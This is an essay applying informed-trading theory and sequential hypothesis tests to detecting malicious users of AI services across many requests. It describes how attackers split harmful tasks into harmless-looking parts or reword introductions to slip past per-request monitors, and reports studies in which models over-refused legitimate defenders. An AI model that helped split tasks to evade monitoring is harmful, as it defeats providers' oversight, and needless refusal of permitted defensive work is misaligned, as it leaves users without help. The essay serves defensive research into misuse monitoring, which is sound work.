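# Inferring malicious intent from sequences of AI queries with the theory of informed trading

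## The problem shared by AI providers and securities dealers

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, cannot observe their users' purposes. Most users want ordinary help, but a few want help with a fraud, a break-in or a weapon, and the company (the *provider*) often has little to go on except what they type. Financial economists have worked on a similar problem since the early 1970s. A *dealer*, or market maker, stands ready to buy and sell a security at posted prices, and some customers know more about the security's value than the dealer does. The dealer cannot tell who they are and has to learn from the orders it receives. The theory of informed trading explains how a dealer can do this and stay in business. It is an open question whether the theory can also help a provider infer malicious intent from a sequence of requests, since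 the two fields have had very little contact.

### One request, three senders

A security researcher might send an AI model the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to repair a program before criminals find the flaw, and a student might send it to finish an assignment. An attacker who has copied somebody else's program could send the same request, falsely claiming the code as their own. OpenAI uses this request as its example of ambiguity in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and concedes that restrictions meant to stop attackers have caused friction for people working in good faith.

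Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by such attackers that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. Because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, the cases don't show the *base rate*, the share of all users who are malicious.

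More text does not necessarily help a provider infer intent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files with names that suggest passwords, downloading them, and then clearing the access logs. The requests differed only in their introductory words, which an attacker can write however he likes, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot, in general, reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone, and they advise judging what the request would accomplish.

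Letting honest users explain themselves doesn't help much either. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned the user's authorization or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The underlying difficulty is more lasting, because defenders have to talk about exploits and payloads in order to stop them, and attackers can easily type a false claim of authorization.

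A provider can use information beyond the text of a query. OpenAI illustrates its *verified access* scheme, which gives wider permissions to users who prove their identity or purpose, by comparing how a single prompt is treated at different access levels. The prompt asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, and the default version of GPT-5.5 flagged it. The wording is the same at every level, but the provider's knowledge of the account differs.

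### What a series of requests can add

Even without proof of a user's identity, a provider usually has more than one message to judge. Linder and colleagues grade four versions of a code-scanning request by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, scanning for the most common security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw contributes a good deal. In the last version, the model carries out most of an attack by also searching the internet for vulnerable machines and running the exploits against them.

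Anyone who asks for the last version in one message reveals their intent. A more careful attacker would ask for the parts on different days, perhaps from different accounts. This is a *split task*, a harmful task divided into requests that each look acceptable (papers usually call it decomposition). A check that judges each request alone can pass every part. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has this limit, because scoring requests one at a time could miss the harmful task they form together, even if the provider knew exactly which requests belonged together.

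The large providers now make the same argument in public. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are seen together, and mentions people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the most sophisticated misuse can run over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so analyzing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic first responded by keeping customers' data for 30 days, starting with its model Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and the company then designed a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud while automated software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs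 of serious misuse. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the two firms described the same problem but disagreed about the remedy.

Both companies had a reason to stress the point, since they were explaining to customers why safety systems needed to work across stored conversations. They argued for it but gave no measurement of how much a history of requests improves detection. A *stateful monitor* is a misuse detector that uses earlier requests as well as the current one. It depends on *linkage*, the provider's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to one person or group.

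A user's query history can also mislead. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester who scans a program, writes an exploit and tries it out follows the same steps in the same order as an attacker. A suspicious-looking sequence is therefore evidence of malice only to the extent that malicious users produce it more often than others do. Dealers face the same problem with a run of buy orders, which can come from informed or uninformed traders.

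### Treynor's dealer

In 1971 Jack Treynor, the editor of the *Financial Analysts Journal*, published a short article there called "The Only Game in Town" under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot, the name of a nineteenth-century editor of *The Economist*. The American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017) credits the article with some of the founding ideas of market microstructure, the study of how trading works in detail and how information gets into prices.

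Treynor sorted a dealer's customers by their reasons for trading. An *informed trader* knows something about an asset's value that the dealer does not. An *uninformed trader* trades for reasons unrelated to private knowledge of value, such as investing savings or raising cash. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022), a teaching summary of Treynor's article, distinguishes a third group, who wrongly believe they have special information. The dealer generally loses to informed traders and gains from everyone else. For the dealer to survive, Treynor wrote, gains from customers who merely need to trade "must exceed his losses to information motivated transactors" (quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, Roşu, 2022).

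Dealers cover their losses to informed traders through the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the price at which a dealer sells and the price at which the dealer buys. Suppose a dealer thinks a share is worth about $100, and offers to buy it at $99 and sell it at $101. A customer who knows that it is worth $104 buys at $101, and the dealer loses $3. Uninformed customers are as likely to sell as to buy, and the dealer gains an average of $1 on each of their trades, so it takes three of them to make up for one informed trade. If the dealer moves the prices to $98 and $102, the loss to the informed customer falls to $2 and the average gain on an uninformed customer rises to $2, so one uninformed trade is enough. The wider spread also deters some informed traders. Someone who knows the share is worth $101.50 will buy at $101 but not at $102.

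So uninformed traders pay for the dealer's losses to informed traders, although neither group need know it. *The Only Game in Town*, reprinted under the author's own name (Treynor, 1995), says the dealer's survival depends on this. *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) turned the idea into a formal pricing model and showed that differences in information alone can create a spread, even if the dealer has no running costs and competition holds profit at zero.

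Economists use the term *adverse selection* for the loss that arises because the better-informed side chooses when to deal. Traders use the term *toxic flow* for orders on which a dealer can expect to lose money. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, explains adverse selection through a mistake traders naturally make, which is to picture the person on the other side as a random member of the investing public, when that person comes from the much smaller group with a reason to trade right now. An AI provider makes the same mistake if it imagines an average user behind every request for exploit code, though picturing an attacker behind each one would be just as wrong.

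### Bayes' rule in odds form

Between those two errors lies a calculation. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person should assign to a hypothesis after seeing new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

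Suppose a dealer believes that one customer in ten is informed, which makes the prior odds 1 to 9. A customer places a large buy order an hour before a company announces its results. If 30% of informed traders would do this and only 5% of uninformed ones would, the likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6. The posterior odds are then 6 to 9, a 40% probability that the customer is informed. A second piece of evidence just as strong would raise the odds to 36 to 9, a probability of 80%. Together the two events make a fairly good case that the customer is informed, though neither is close to conclusive alone.

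The second multiplication is valid only if, given the first order, the second is still six times as probable from an informed trader as from an uninformed one. If the customer had already decided to buy a large block in two halves, the second order would follow from the first whether or not the customer was informed. Its likelihood ratio would then be about 1, and the probability would stay at 40%.

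The claim that a request's text cannot settle who sent it means exactly that the ratio is 1. If attackers and honest users are equally likely to send certain words, seeing those words does not change the odds that the sender is an attacker. For "find vulnerabilities in my code", the ratio depends on which honest users are compared with attackers. Attackers presumably send it more often than users in general, who ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so it should raise the odds somewhat. If the comparison is with people who work in computer security, the ratio may be close to 1.

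Estimating the likelihood ratio requires data on both attackers and legitimate users, but the available studies tend to cover only one group. Campbell and colleagues collected requests only from defenders. Their figures measure how models react to a claim of authorization, but not whether attackers make that claim more often than defenders do. Linder and colleagues ask experts to rate how often legitimate users would make a given request, and treat rarity as a possible sign of malice. That rating is close to the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Without the numerator, which is how often attackers would make the same request, an unusual request from a harmless user looks as suspicious as one from an attacker.

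The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's warnings. A monitor's *recall* is the share of malicious users or requests that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of benign ones that it flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is recall divided by the false positive rate. If a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of benign ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 90. Most flagged users are still innocent if the base rate of malicious users is low enough.

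### A proposed correspondence

Repeated but limited searches found no published paper or system that applies a dealer's model directly to the users of an AI provider. Two works come close. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulate small populations of honest, opportunistic and deceptive software agents, and give each interaction a probability of being beneficial. They define the "quality gap" as the average probability among accepted interactions minus the average among rejected ones, and describe it as the counterpart of the adverse selection spread. A negative gap means that the system accepts worse interactions, on average, than it rejects. The analogy is loose, because a dealer sets a spread in advance and the quality gap is calculated afterwards. In their simulations, strict rules cut the population's total welfare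 by more than 40% without making it safer.

*Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) models a situation closer to the provider's. It includes benign users, malicious users and a defender who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and decides which prompts to inspect. The defender aims to save computing power and waiting time. The malicious users mix harmless and harmful prompts at random, which makes them easier opponents than an informed trader, who chooses when to trade.

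The pairs below are therefore proposals, and each could fail.

| Dealer's market | AI provider | Proposal to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | Malicious user | Private intent leaves a trace in requests, as private knowledge does in orders |
| Order | Request | A provider can assign likelihood ratios to free text, which varies far more than a buy or a sell |
| Bid-ask spread | Friction, such as refusals, delays and identity checks | Friction puts off malicious users more than it burdens the rest |
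| Trading loss | Harm | A provider can estimate harm well enough to weigh it against friction |

The match between informed traders and malicious users is imperfect, because knowledge makes a trader informed, regardless of motive. Brigida's mistaken traders want to beat the dealer just as much as informed traders do, but the dealer makes money from them. Their nearest equivalent among AI users is someone who intends harm but lacks the skill to cause any, even with a model's help. A provider that looks only for bad intent will put this person in the same class as a capable attacker. Informed traders also benefit the market because their orders bring private information into prices, and it is hard to name a comparable benefit from attackers.

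A dealer earns income from the spread, whereas refusing a query brings the provider no income to offset the harm it fails to prevent. The comparison between dealers and providers looks weakest on harm. A dealer who sells a share for $101 when it is worth $104 loses $3 and finds out once the news is public. The victim of a break-in is usually a stranger to the provider, which may never hear that it happened. The provider therefore has far fewer chances than a dealer to learn which of its suspicions were right.

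## How a dealer learns from orders and sets prices

A dealer can start learning what a security is worth long before the news is public, because every order is weak evidence of its value. Glosten and Milgrom worked out how a dealer should use that evidence to set prices. Their model allows for any range of values. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) uses a simpler version in which the security is worth either 0 or 1, which is enough to derive the main results by hand.

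### The rules of the model

Contracts on prediction markets such as Kalshi are assets of this kind. Each pays a fixed sum if some event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning to model how much their prices move.

Suppose the dealer starts with a prior of one half on each of the two values. One trader in five is informed and knows the value. The rest are uninformed and equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer knows these proportions.

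The dealer posts a bid and an ask, each good for one unit. A trader drawn at random arrives and accepts one of them. An informed trader buys if the asset is worth 1 and sells if it is worth 0. The dealer may change both prices before the next trader arrives. Traders are anonymous, so the dealer would not recognize one who came back.

### Why competition fixes the prices

Suppose a dealer's ask is high enough to earn a profit on the average sale. A rival can ask slightly less, take all the buyers and still make money. Dealers keep undercutting each other until the expected profit is zero, and they stop there because any lower price would lose money. The same argument applies to the bid.

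Profits on one side of the market cannot offset losses on the other. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) shows this for a related game between two or more dealers. A dealer that lost money when buying and made money when selling would withdraw its bid and keep its ask, so expected profit has to be zero on each side separately.

The break-even prices are therefore:

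**ask = expected value of the asset, given that the next trader buys**

**bid = expected value of the asset, given that the next trader sells**

The dealer sets the ask before the next trader arrives. Because the ask applies only if that trader buys, the dealer can set it to allow for what a purchase would reveal about the asset's value. Glosten and Milgrom describe the result as a price the dealer will not regret, because after selling at the ask, the dealer raises its estimate of the asset's value to exactly the price it received.

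The ask in the example depends on how often purchases occur under each value. If the asset is worth 1, all the informed traders buy (20% of arrivals) and so do half of the uninformed (another 40%), so 60% of arrivals are purchases. If the asset is worth 0, only the uninformed buy, so 40% are. The likelihood ratio of a purchase is therefore 60/40, or 1.5. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60 that the asset is worth 1. Because the asset is worth either 1 or 0, that probability is also its expected value, and the ask is 0.60. The likelihood ratio of a sale is 40/60, which gives a bid of 0.40.

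If a fraction α of traders are informed, a purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 1 by (1 + α)/(1 − α), and a sale divides them by the same number.

The dealer breaks even at a price of 0.60. Out of 100 purchases, about 60 happen when the asset is worth 1, and the dealer loses 0.40 on each, or about 24 in total. The other 40 or so happen when it is worth 0, and the dealer gains 0.60 on each, which is also about 24 in total.

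*The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (Nakamura, 2026) gives formulas for what each kind of trader gains or loses. In this example, an informed trader gains 0.40 per trade and an uninformed one loses 0.10. There are four uninformed traders for each informed one, so total gains equal total losses. An uninformed trader's average loss is half the spread, and *Generalized second law of thermodynamics in the Glosten-Milgrom model* (Carmier, 2022) shows that this remains true as the dealer's beliefs change.

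### From one order to many

Suppose the first trader buys. The dealer's estimate is now 0.60, which becomes the prior for the next round. Another purchase would raise the odds from 1.5 to 2.25, so the new ask is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. A sale would bring the odds back to 1, so the new bid is 0.50. Both prices have gone up, although the dealer has received no news and knows nothing about the buyer.

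The dealer repeats the calculation after every order. Touzo and colleagues show that after a given number of orders, the prices depend only on how many were purchases, not on their sequence. Each purchase cancels one sale, so the dealer only needs to track the number of purchases minus the number of sales.

| Purchases minus sales so far | Dealer's estimate | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
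| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the asset is worth 1, purchases make up 60% of orders and sales 40%, so purchases outnumber sales by an average of one for every five orders. As orders accumulate, the estimate rises toward 1 and the spread shrinks toward zero. But the estimate can fall at first. There is a 16% chance that the first two orders are both sales, which would lower it to 0.31.

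Glosten and Milgrom give an approximate formula for how long the learning takes. Starting from even odds, the average number of orders needed to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the true value is:

**log 99 ÷ [α × log((1 + α)/(1 − α))]**

With 20% of traders informed, this comes to about 57 orders. With 10% informed it is about 229, so halving the informed share quadruples the wait. If nobody is informed, the dealer never learns anything, because it learns from the same traders it loses money to. *ZeroSwap* (2023), which studies automated dealers for cryptocurrency, proves that quotes converge on the true price exponentially fast unless no traders are informed.

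A larger informed share therefore has two opposite effects on the spread. It makes the first spread wider, 0.20 with 20% informed compared with 0.10 with 10%, but it also makes the spread shrink faster. Roşu finds that if the asset's value keeps moving, so that the dealer never finishes learning, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run. The spread then depends on how much the value moves between trades and not on the informed share. Onger and Foscari also find that spreads can widen purely because an asset has become more volatile. So an outsider can't conclude from a wide spread that many informed traders are present.

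### When trade stops

If uninformed traders accept any price, as they have so far, the market can't close, however many informed traders there are, because the dealer can always break even with a wide enough spread. With 90% of traders informed, the quotes would be 0.05 and 0.95, and the uninformed would keep trading even at these prices.

In practice, some uninformed traders would leave without trading. Glosten and Milgrom allow for this by giving each uninformed trader a personal reason to value the asset above or below its expected value. Their second example spreads these valuations evenly between zero and twice the expected value. For the asset worth 0 or 1, with a prior of one half, that range is 0 to 1. An uninformed trader buys if his valuation is above the ask, sells if it is below the bid, and otherwise doesn't trade.

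At an ask of A, a fraction 1 − A of the uninformed traders will buy. The dealer breaks even when its expected loss to informed buyers equals its expected gain from uninformed ones:

**α × ½ × (1 − A) = (1 − α) × (1 − A) × (A − ½)**

The left side multiplies the chance that the trader is informed by the chance that the asset is worth 1 and by the loss on the sale. On the right are the chance that the trader is uninformed, the chance that such a trader wants to buy, and the average gain. The term 1 − A cancels, which leaves:

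**A = ½ + α/[2(1 − α)]**

When 20% of traders are informed, the ask is about 0.63 and the bid about 0.38, slightly worse than before, and a quarter of the uninformed traders leave without trading. At 40%, the quotes are 0.83 and 0.17, and two thirds of the uninformed leave. At 50%, the ask reaches 1, the most the asset could be worth, so nobody has a reason to buy. The dealer would expect a loss at any ask below 1, and raising the ask toward 1 doesn't fix this, because each increase drives away uninformed buyers in the same proportion as it reduces the loss per informed trader.

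The 50% threshold is specific to this example. Glosten and Milgrom used a share worth either $1 or $11, and their dealer has no workable ask with only 30% of traders informed if the higher value initially seems unlikely (a prior of 0.2, for instance).

A closed market tends to stay closed because the dealer learns nothing without orders. Its disadvantage lasts until the informed traders leave or the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom saw this as a defect of competition, which forces a dealer to break even on every trade. In their example, everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten, 1989) developed this idea. A dealer without competitors can average its profits across trades, so it can keep a market open when there is a lot of informed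 trading.

Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *A Myersonian Framework for Optimal Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers*, find that even a dealer with no competitors will not trade at any price if every trader is perfectly informed. They also find that such a dealer keeps a gap between its buying and selling prices when no trader is informed, just to increase its profit.

Researchers disagree about how much competition contributes to market breakdown. Mailath and Nöldeke (2007), in *Does Competitive Pricing Cause Market Breakdown under Extreme Adverse Selection?*, define breakdown as a situation where the only possible equilibrium is no trade. They study a market in which, whatever the price, there could be an informed trader whom the dealer would rather avoid. Competition does not cause breakdown in that market, because if any pricing scheme can support trade without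 an expected loss, competitive pricing can too. They accept that competition can contribute to breakdown in less extreme settings such as Glosten and Milgrom's. The cause matters in practice because giving a dealer more freedom to set prices could reopen a market that competition had shut down, but not one where there is too little to gain from trade.

### Learning a value and learning who somebody is

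The dealer in this model never identifies an informed trader. The first purchase raises the estimated value from 0.50 to 0.60, but the probability that the buyer is informed stays at 20%. Before the dealer has learned anything, informed and uninformed traders are both as likely to buy as to sell, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the buyer is informed.

The dealer learns a little about the buyer from the second purchase. After the first purchase, the dealer thinks the asset is worth 1 with probability 0.60, so it expects an informed trader to buy 60% of the time and an uninformed one 50% of the time. A purchase is therefore 1.2 times as likely to come from an informed trader as from an uninformed one, and the probability that this buyer is informed rises to 23%. Even learning the asset's true value would leave the dealer with a lot of doubt about who was informed. If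 the asset proves to be worth 1, every seller must have been uninformed, but there were on average two uninformed buyers for each informed one.

The calculation changes when the dealer knows that several orders came from the same person. Suppose one trader buys three times before the dealer has any other evidence. An informed trader would do this whenever the asset is worth 1, which has probability 1/2. Someone choosing at random would do it with probability 1/8. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that this trader is informed rises from 20% to 50%. If three different traders had each bought once, the dealer's estimate of the asset's value would have reached 0.77, but each buyer would be only about 26% likely to be informed.

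For an AI provider, inferring malicious intent is much closer to learning about an individual trader than to learning an asset's value. A dealer can pool orders from strangers to learn the value because all informed traders are acting on the same fact. Malicious users mostly have separate plans, so outside a coordinated campaign their combined requests have no single hidden value to reveal.

Both calculations also start from a known informed share. Glosten and Milgrom assume that the dealer knows the statistical pattern by which informed and uninformed traders arrive. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), a survey of research on price formation, calls this assumption not necessarily very realistic. If a dealer believes that 10% of traders are informed but the true share is 20%, it starts with quotes of 0.45 and 0.55, loses an average of 0.05 on the first trade,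 and then revises its prices too slowly after each order.

*A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (Çetin and Lin, 2026) partly relaxes the assumption. Its dealers don't know how many informed traders are present, but they know the probability of each number. In the simplest case, there is either one informed trader or none, and the asset is worth 1 or −1. If the dealers put the chance of an informed trader at 20%, the spread is 0.40, compared with 2 if they were certain one was present. The informed trader, when present, earns more than if the dealers had known. If there could be more than one, dealers can't set prices from the average number alone, because the price of a large order depends on the whole distribution. Similarly, an AI provider might need to know more than the average number of attackers on its service.

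### What the result depends on

The break-even condition requires gains and losses to be in the same unit. The dealer can offset a loss of 24 to some buyers with a gain of 24 from others because both are sums of money. Without a common unit, the dealer could still update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it could not use the model to set a price. Glosten and Milgrom also assume that the dealer is indifferent to risk and has unlimited cash and stock, so a loss today never prevents it from trading tomorrow.

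The dealer also has to read each order correctly. Nakamura considers a trading system that protects privacy by sometimes showing the dealer a purchase as a sale, or a sale as a purchase. If this happens 10% of the time and 20% of traders are informed, the spread narrows from 0.20 to 0.16 because the dealer learns less from each order. The dealer loses an average of 0.02 per trade, which a fee has to cover.

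Undercutting reliably drives expected profit to zero only if prices can move by very small amounts. If the dealers in the example could quote only 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, they would ask 0.75 and make an expected profit of 0.15 per sale, because the next price down would lose money. Onger and Foscari show that price steps create new equilibria, which in their game approach the continuous-price result as the steps get smaller. The steps are largest for a provider that can only answer or refuse, because it has, in effect, only two prices.

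Finally, the asset's value has to become public. Glosten and Milgrom set a date after which informed traders have no advantage, such as just after a company announces its earnings. The dealer can then compare its losses with what it expected and correct its estimate of the informed share. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) proposes a faster version, in which the dealer measures how far the price moves shortly after each trade and counts moves above a threshold as signs of informed trading. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the threshold, since prices also jump for unrelated reasons. A dealer with no later price to check would have to estimate the informed share from the balance of purchases and sales alone, which is the approach behind the PIN statistic.

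## Updating a belief about a user from successive requests

A dealer who knows that the same trader made three purchases in a row can raise the probability that this trader is informed from 20% to 50%. An AI provider can use the same calculation to update the probability that a user is malicious. The simplest version assumes that each account belongs to one person, who is either malicious or benign and never changes. Real users don't always fit these assumptions, but this version still shows how much evidence a provider needs.

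### A running sum

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each request. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the provider can keep one number for each user and update it as requests arrive:

**new log odds = old log odds + log(likelihood ratio of the request)**

Even odds have a logarithm of zero, and the number is negative as long as the user is more likely to be benign.

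Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999, and their natural logarithm is −11.5. The provider runs every request through a classifier, which flags 1% of benign users' requests and 3% of malicious users' requests. The 3% is low because attackers also make ordinary requests, and the parts of a task split across several requests can look harmless. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 and adds 1.10 to the log odds. An unflagged request has a likelihood ratio of 97/99 and subtracts about 0.02, so about 54 unflagged requests cancel one flag.

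A malicious user's average request therefore changes the log odds by:

**0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.013**

At that rate, the log odds take about 875 requests to rise from −11.5 to 0, which is even odds. Each request from a benign user lowers the log odds by 0.009 on average.

Individual users vary a lot around these averages. After 875 requests, a typical malicious user has collected about 26 flags, but 21 or 31 would not be unusual. With 21 flags, the odds are still about 350 to 1 against malice, and with 31 they are about 200 to 1 in favor. A provider that acted at even odds would be wrong half the time. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 350 more requests on average.

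One request in this example carries about as much information as one order in Glosten and Milgrom's market when 8% of traders are informed. But the provider starts from odds of 100,000 to 1 against the user being malicious, whereas the dealer in their market can start from even odds on whether the asset's value is high or low.

A better classifier would help the provider more than a narrower pool of suspects. If the provider tested only a group in which one user in 1,000 was malicious, it would still need about 525 requests to reach even odds that a user was malicious. If the classifier flagged 30% of malicious users' requests instead of 3%, the provider would need about 15.

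### Wald's two thresholds

The provider also needs a rule for when to act on the sum. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the standard one, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each request, the provider multiplies all the likelihood ratios so far, leaving out the prior, and compares the product with two thresholds. It raises an alarm about the user if the product is above the upper threshold and clears the user if it is below the lower one. Otherwise, it waits for another request.

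The thresholds depend only on the error rates that the provider will tolerate. If f is the share of benign users who set off an alarm, and m is the share of malicious users whom the test clears, then:

**upper threshold = (1 − m)/f**

**lower threshold = m/(1 − f)**

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) explains where the upper threshold comes from. If the test raises an alarm only at a ratio of 18 or more, every history that ends in an alarm is at least 18 times as probable from a malicious user as from a benign one. Malicious users are therefore at least 18 times as likely as benign users to set off an alarm. *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to a language model's reasoning, gives thresholds of 18 and about 0.105 for a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate.

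With those thresholds, the test would take an average of about 180 requests to reach a verdict on a malicious user in the running example, and about 216 on a benign one. This is much faster than 875 because a ratio of 18 is much weaker evidence. Someone who reaches it is still benign with odds of more than 5,000 to 1. (How strict the threshold should be depends on what each kind of error costs.)

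Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the proof applies to the exact thresholds for the chosen error rates, which the simple formulas above only approximate. The formulas assume that the product lands exactly on a threshold, but it usually jumps past, as when a flag takes it from 17 to 51. Fischer and Ramdas enlarge each step to compensate for this overshoot, which lets the test stop sooner while keeping the false alarm rate within its limit.

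Jung and colleagues applied Wald's test to a problem similar to the provider's: detecting attackers who look for vulnerable servers by trying many network addresses, most of which have no server behind them. They assumed that 80% of a benign computer's connection attempts succeed and 20% of an attacker's do, so each failure has a likelihood ratio of 4. For a 1% false alarm rate and a 1% miss rate, the upper threshold is 99, and four failures in a row are enough to exceed it.

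On a day's traffic at a large research laboratory, the test caught all 122 attackers that the laboratory's existing system had identified, after each had tried an average of four addresses. The existing system needed about 21. The test also raised 33 false alarms among 2,811 benign computers. These results slightly overstate the test's performance, because the researchers had used the share of failed connections to help decide which computers were benign, and they describe their reasoning as nearly circular. The provider's version of the test is slower because malicious users give themselves away in only 3% of their requests, whereas the model for network attackers assumes that 80% of their attempts fail.

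### Looking after every request

If a provider ran an ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate after every request, to see whether a user's share of flagged requests was above 1%, almost every benign user would eventually fail, because each test is another chance for a false positive. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

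An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that avoids the trap. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the user is benign. In the running example, the best bet triples the gambler's money when the classifier flags a request and takes away about 2% when it doesn't. If the user is benign, the average result of a $1 bet is:

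**0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (97/99) = 1**

So the gambler can't expect to profit if the user is benign, but the money tends to grow if the user is malicious. The gambler's money always equals the product of the likelihood ratios so far.

By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20 when the bets are fair. A provider that raises an alarm at $20 will therefore flag at most 5% of benign users, however often it checks and however long they stay. This limit does not depend on the base rate of malicious users, but the probability that a flagged user is malicious does. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, the money has to reach $99,999 before a user is as likely to be malicious as benign.

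This one-sided test never clears a user of suspicion. Fischer and Ramdas note that it will eventually detect every malicious user if its assumptions are right, but detection may take longer than the attack.

### Sequential tests against a single threshold

In practice, the provider doesn't know the 1% and the 3%, so it has to estimate likelihood ratios from labeled examples. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Another model scores each step, and the method estimates how much more probable the scores so far would be if the task were going to fail than if it were going to succeed. It raises an alarm when that ratio passes a threshold, which is set from the highest ratio reached during each of a sample of successful tasks.

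A few hundred labeled tasks were enough in their experiments, which tolerated fairly high false alarm rates. Their formula requires at least 59 successful tasks to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to limit them to one in 100,000. A provider would need that many users it knew to be benign, and it would have to find and remove the roughly three malicious users in a random sample of that size.

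To test whether the added complexity of e-valuator was worthwhile, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two versions of it with a simpler rule that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They used labeled examples to set the threshold in two ways. One keeps false alarms within the limit on average, and the other, stricter way does so with high probability. Every monitor used the same scores and examples.

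One set of tests looked for wrong answers to mathematics problems. The others looked for harmful answers, both in conversations where people had deliberately tried to provoke them and in FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges. The results were mixed:

| | Single threshold | E-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Within the limits | Within the limits, except for one version at limits of 5% and 10% with the weaker mathematics model |
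| Recall | Higher on FineHarm | Higher on the provoked conversations |
| Speed | Earlier alarms in every test | Later alarms |

The version that exceeded its limit relies on Ville's inequality, which guarantees the limit only when the likelihood ratios are exact. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen similar failures and attributed them to estimation error.

Recall depended heavily on the quality of the scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scores came from a model trained for that dataset, but stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, where they came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. In the mathematics test, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the scoring model with the answering model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. They conclude that a monitor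 can only be as good as its signal. This fits the running example, where a better classifier cut the wait from 875 requests to 15.

These results don't mean that a provider can ignore history. Llama Guard scored the whole conversation so far at each turn, so even the single threshold took earlier turns into account. None of the tests tracked a user across conversations. The speed comparison also counts only the cases that each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones can look fast.

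Sadhuka and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about single thresholds. On one set of questions, with a false alarm limit of 40%, their method caught 78% of failures, compared with 36% for a calibrated threshold. Their method was also faster on mathematics. The two groups used different scoring models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

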